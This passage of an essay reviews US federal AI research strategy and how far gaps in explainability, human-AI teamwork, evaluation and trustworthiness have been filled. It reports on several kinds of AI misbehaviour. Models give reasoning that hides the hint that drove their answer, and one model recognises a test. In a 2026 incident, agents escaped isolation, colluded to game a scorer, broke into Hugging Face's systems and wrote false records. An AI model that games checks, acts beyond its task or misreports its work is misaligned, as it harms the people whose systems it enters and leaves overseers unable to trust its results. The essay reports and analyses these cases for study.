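The section on collaboration changed most. The council kept the three roles from 2016 but wanted to go beyond them, to machines that anticipate what their human teammates can do and intend to do. It asked for models that predict how well a particular team will perform, and for recorders that let investigators study failures, much as they do after an air crash. It also warned that a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves the machine's decisions, does not always catch errors and may only make a system look safer. This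 warning weakens a common answer to unreliable AI, such as Golden's 2016 proposal that a clinician approve every decision.

Two other ideas from 2016 appeared in this version. The council asked how the design of AI tools affects whether people keep their skills, which Vallor had wondered about. It also suggested drug trials and the monitoring of medical devices as possible models for governing AI, as Olney had for showing that a system is safe. There is no sign that officials got either idea from the 2016 answers, and both are fairly obvious.

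The National Science and Technology Council also divided explanation into two problems. Engineers have to find out how a model reached its output, which is hard for deep learning, and the people affected have to be able to make sense of the result in their own situation. A correct technical account can still leave those people confused, because speakers tend to overestimate how well others understand what they say. For example, an engineer might know exactly which numbers led a bank's model to refuse a loan and still be unable to tell the applicant anything useful. The council concluded that solving this would need research into communication as well as computing.

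The update's new material on evaluation included standards for auditing and monitoring AI systems. The update also ends with a section on evaluating how agencies carry out the plan, more than four years after officials spoke of measuring progress.

### The rewrite begun in 2025

In April 2025, under the Trump administration, NITRD asked on behalf of OSTP how to rewrite the 2023 plan to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI". It said the new plan would cover three to five years and serve economic growth, national security and "human flourishing". NITRD published 333 responses, about twice as many as in 2016, even though this time it removed duplicates and off-topic submissions.

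The Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and campaigners, advised the government to keep the nine strategies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, wanted to refocus the plan on adoption and performance. The Partnership has the stronger economic argument on performance, because companies already have strong reasons to improve their products' performance without public research. ITIF has a better case on adoption, at least in public agencies and small organisations that cannot pay for their own research. But research on explanation and testing may also increase adoption, since a hospital that cannot tell when a system is wrong has good reason not to adopt it.

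In July 2025 the administration published America's AI Action Plan. The website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. In the plan, officials promised a new research plan and wanted it to prioritize making AI systems easier to interpret, easier to control and harder to attack. Although the stated goal of federal policy had changed from managing risk to winning a race, the policy still included explainability and safety, two of the main concerns of 2016.

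The new research plan had apparently still not appeared by early December 2026, 18 months after the comments closed. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", although that could refer to another document. The 2023 update therefore seems to be the latest version, and the current administration wants to replace it. OSTP's director is now Michael Kratsios, who signed the letter introducing the 2019 update. That update kept every strategy from the previous plan.

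Meanwhile, other documents have begun to direct research money. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) discusses two from that summer that could alter which scientists and projects the government funds. In August the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) referred agencies to a separate memorandum for their fiscal year 2028 research budget priorities. Such a memorandum may affect an agency more than a strategic plan does, because it comes while the agency is preparing its budget request. It can also set priorities for agencies, which Amazon wanted the strategic plan to do.

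### What the government spends

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* gives spending figures of about $1.1 billion for 2015 and $1.2 billion for 2016. These exclude classified work and cover "AI-related technologies", a loosely defined category. NITRD had no group coordinating AI research at the time. By 2019 it had one, which reported government-wide AI spending each year, and by 2023 AI had its own category in NITRD's accounts. Later totals could therefore rise partly because officials got better at finding and labelling the spending.

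The most prominent recent figure is the $5 billion the government has pledged for AI in science. Kovac (2026) reported the pledge in July in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, along with a fall in overall federal science funding in 2027. The $5 billion is not one year's spending, and much of it may pay for using AI instead of studying it. A biologist who searches for new drugs with an AI system, for example, does not have to find out why the system works or when it will fail. Comparing the pledge with the $1.1 billion of 2015 would therefore not show whether research on explainability, safety or evaluation has grown.

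## How far have the gaps been filled?

Results are a better guide to how far research has filled the gaps than even accurate spending figures, because money can pay for work that fails. A gap can reasonably be counted as filled if a method exists, someone has shown that it works on current systems, and people are using it. A gap that meets only some of these conditions is partly filled. The second condition matters because a technique that explained the image-labelling models of 2016 may be useless on a chatbot. The third matters because techniques that work can go unused, as Banifatemi complained in 2016.

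### Explainability

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot research for the US military, was planning work on explanation before OSTP asked about it. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the agency made the plan in 2015 and that the research ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted people who use AI systems to be able to understand, trust and manage them.

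Some of DARPA's teams built explanations, while another used psychology to work out how to test them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) described tests of whether an explanation improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. The 2016 strategic plan had no such test. The results were less satisfying. One university team compared four arrangements of two kinds of explanation, one highlighting what had most influenced the system and the other showing the reward it predicted for each choice. Some arrangements had strengths, but none was clearly the best.

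DARPA's programme ended before chatbots came into wide use. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a method for looking inside a language model. One of their examples was a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer whole, or it might have got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found out in four steps:

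1. They trained a second, more readable model to imitate the first one's internal calculations. It is made of "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. They ran the sentence and recorded which features became active.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others, which gave them a diagram of the route from "Dallas" to "Austin". It passed through features for Texas.
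4. They tested the diagram on the original model. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last step is the most important, because a diagram could look plausible and still be wrong. Lindsey and his colleagues changed something inside the model, much as Datta and his colleagues had changed one input at a time. But they got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

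They also found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the size of the answer and the other finding its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it wrongly said that it had carried the one, as schoolchildren learn to do.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text looks like the coherent story Winston and Sussman wanted. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it reports the models' actual reasons. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a full account of its reasons would mention the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per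 cent. A bank's model with the same flaw could refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode and write only about income.

Written reasoning can still be very useful to investigators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in 2026. Its staff and staff of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 records of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to find out why agents had attacked another company's computers that July. They found much of the answer in the agents' reasoning, where the agents had written openly about cheating.

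The gap has been partly filled, mostly for experts. Engineers and investigators now use methods that work some of the time on current systems. A customer whom a bank refuses is not much better off than she would have been in 2016, because she cannot tell whether the reason a model gives her is the real one.

### Human-AI collaboration

In the cancer study that officials cited in 2016, a pathologist and an AI system together made fewer errors than either alone. That result turns out to be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

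The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If scores on a test have a spread of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the teams averaged 2.3 points lower.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
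| Team compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2024 average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the team did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI identified birds in photographs with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In the same researchers' test on fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the problem will become more common as AI improves, because people will more often be the weaker partner.

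Teams did worse on decisions between fixed options. They did better at creating things such as text or images, although the average gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Explanations made no significant difference, which casts some doubt on Smith's 2016 argument that they would help people judge how far to trust a system.

One possible reason is that most participants never learned whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same experiments and found that the few that gave people feedback tended to show teams outperforming both the person and the AI working alone, especially when the AI also explained its answers. This explanation is plausible, because people need to find out when an adviser was wrong to learn when to trust it, but it rests on a handful of studies.

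The 2026 figures come from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents found 420 papers and extracted the numbers. Newer AI has not changed the basic result. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, and so was dividing a task between person and machine. Dividing the task was also associated with better results compared with the stronger of the two working alone. The experiments differ in many other ways, so these associations may not be causal. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most researchers still leave out the comparison that would show whether the person was needed. People checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

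Some teams of people and AI do perform well. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people in a classroom play a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. The AI alone scored 0.482 on a scale where higher means more profit, and people who had only a standard formula's advice scored 0.466. People who read the AI's recommendation and reasons and made the final decision scored 0.534. They helped most when the AI did not detect that a shipment was missing. But when the AI placed the orders and people only gave it general guidance every few rounds, the score was 0.464, no better than without the AI. With the same game and the same kind of AI, how much people helped depended on how the researchers divided control.

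*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from programmers' real work. It followed 802 developers at a software company over 28 months, the sort of long study that Sidner had found missing for robots. The company's technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. The company came close to that target in April 2026.

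The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew only by half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The company did not undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality did not obviously collapse, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its gains are probably near the top of what firms can expect.

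Writing more code with AI tools does not necessarily produce more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers and estimated that the full set of AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180 per cent, but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not. The data cannot show whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people have not found them yet.

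Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the steps that people still do, such as review. They estimate that AI output and human effort substitute for each other very weakly, with an elasticity of 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, where the two count equally, that elasticity gives

*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)*

Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would bring it no higher than 1.26. Raising output further requires making the reviewing faster or doing without it, and the company that He and colleagues studied did without some of it.

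This gap is also partly filled. AI that helps people do more is clearly in use, and much of it works. But there is still no general way to make a person and an AI system perform better together than the stronger of them does alone, which was the goal of human-AI teams in 2016.

### Evaluation

SWE-bench Verified was for a time a standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, writes a fix, and passes if the fixed program passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the test, stopped reporting scores on it. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

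The first is that many of the checks were bad. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks. In one task, the hidden checks required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. The flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the whole test, so a model that passed everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

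The second reason is that models had seen the answers, because the faults and their repairs are public and end up in training data. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. Google's model did this for one task given only the task's reference number. A high score could therefore reflect memory as well as skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

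OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of that test's tasks are broken too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80 per cent must have passed some of them. This can happen partly because some of the checks are too loose and accept incomplete repairs, so flaws in a test can raise a score as well as lower it.

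Models can also recognise that they are taking a test. One SWE-bench task could only be passed by adding an option that its description did not specify. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 added it after noting in its reasoning that the option had appeared in a later version of the software and that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". NIST (2026) has also published research on how AI agents try to cheat on evaluations.

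The effect on a programming test is a score that is too high, but the effect on a safety test could be worse. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of ordinary cases but in only 1 per cent of the cases it recognises as tests, and it recognises eight tests in ten. Testers would measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, less than a third of the 10 per cent rate in ordinary cases. Running more of the same tests would reduce the random error in that measurement but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

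The federal government is working on better methods. By March 2026 NIST had issued draft guidelines for automated evaluations, which were still open for public comment, a publication on the statistics of evaluation, and one on monitoring AI after release, a subject the American College of Radiology had asked about in 2016. NIST had also built a system that searches for attacks on AI agents, because fixed security tests often make models look more robust than they are against attackers who adapt. Agreements with AI companies let its staff examine models before and after release. All this work is recent.

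The third condition is easily met because people use evaluations constantly, but the second is harder to meet. A good test of a current model may stop working within months, as its answers spread or models reach its ceiling, and developers may rely on it for some time before anyone notices. Researchers have become better at finding such faults, partly by using AI to look for them, but the evaluation gap remains only partly filled.

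### Trustworthiness

In 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides trustworthiness into seven qualities. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. This is more useful than a general call for trustworthy AI because a buyer can ask about each quality separately. But the framework doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them, and the qualities can conflict. For example, a bank that collects data on ethnicity to check for bias reduces its customers' privacy.

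The 2025 action plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised version as future work, so it is not yet clear what will happen to the part on fairness.

An incident in July 2026 shows how far a current system can be from meeting the definition. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security test in which agents try to break into faulty software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway.

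The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised this as unethical and outside their task. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. This is the reward hacking that the Future of Humanity Institute described in 2016, on a much larger scale than in the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess.

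Agents had put false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that the investigators studied. The false entries they found were small trials, and Greenblatt writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives but not about accountability, because a false record misleads human readers whether or not the agent had them in mind.

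The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and METR and OpenAI agreed on its seven questions, most of which resemble ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the cuts it marks. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the records, though they admit the AI was often unreliable. Most of the activity came from an internal model and about 5 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is weak evidence about how often AI products misbehave in ordinary use.

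The attack is stronger evidence against a common way of testing AI systems. In 2016 Beltran proposed running a system through random situations and counting the errors, but the statistics depended on each run being independent of the others. About 20 per cent of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one of them found a way to read Hugging Face's files, and soon afterwards over 90 per cent were. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. A tester who ran the same agents one at a time would have seen none of this cooperation, however many runs she did.

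Trustworthiness is the least filled of the four gaps. NIST has defined it, and companies use many partial safeguards, but nobody has shown a method that reliably keeps current agents within their task when cheating would raise their score.
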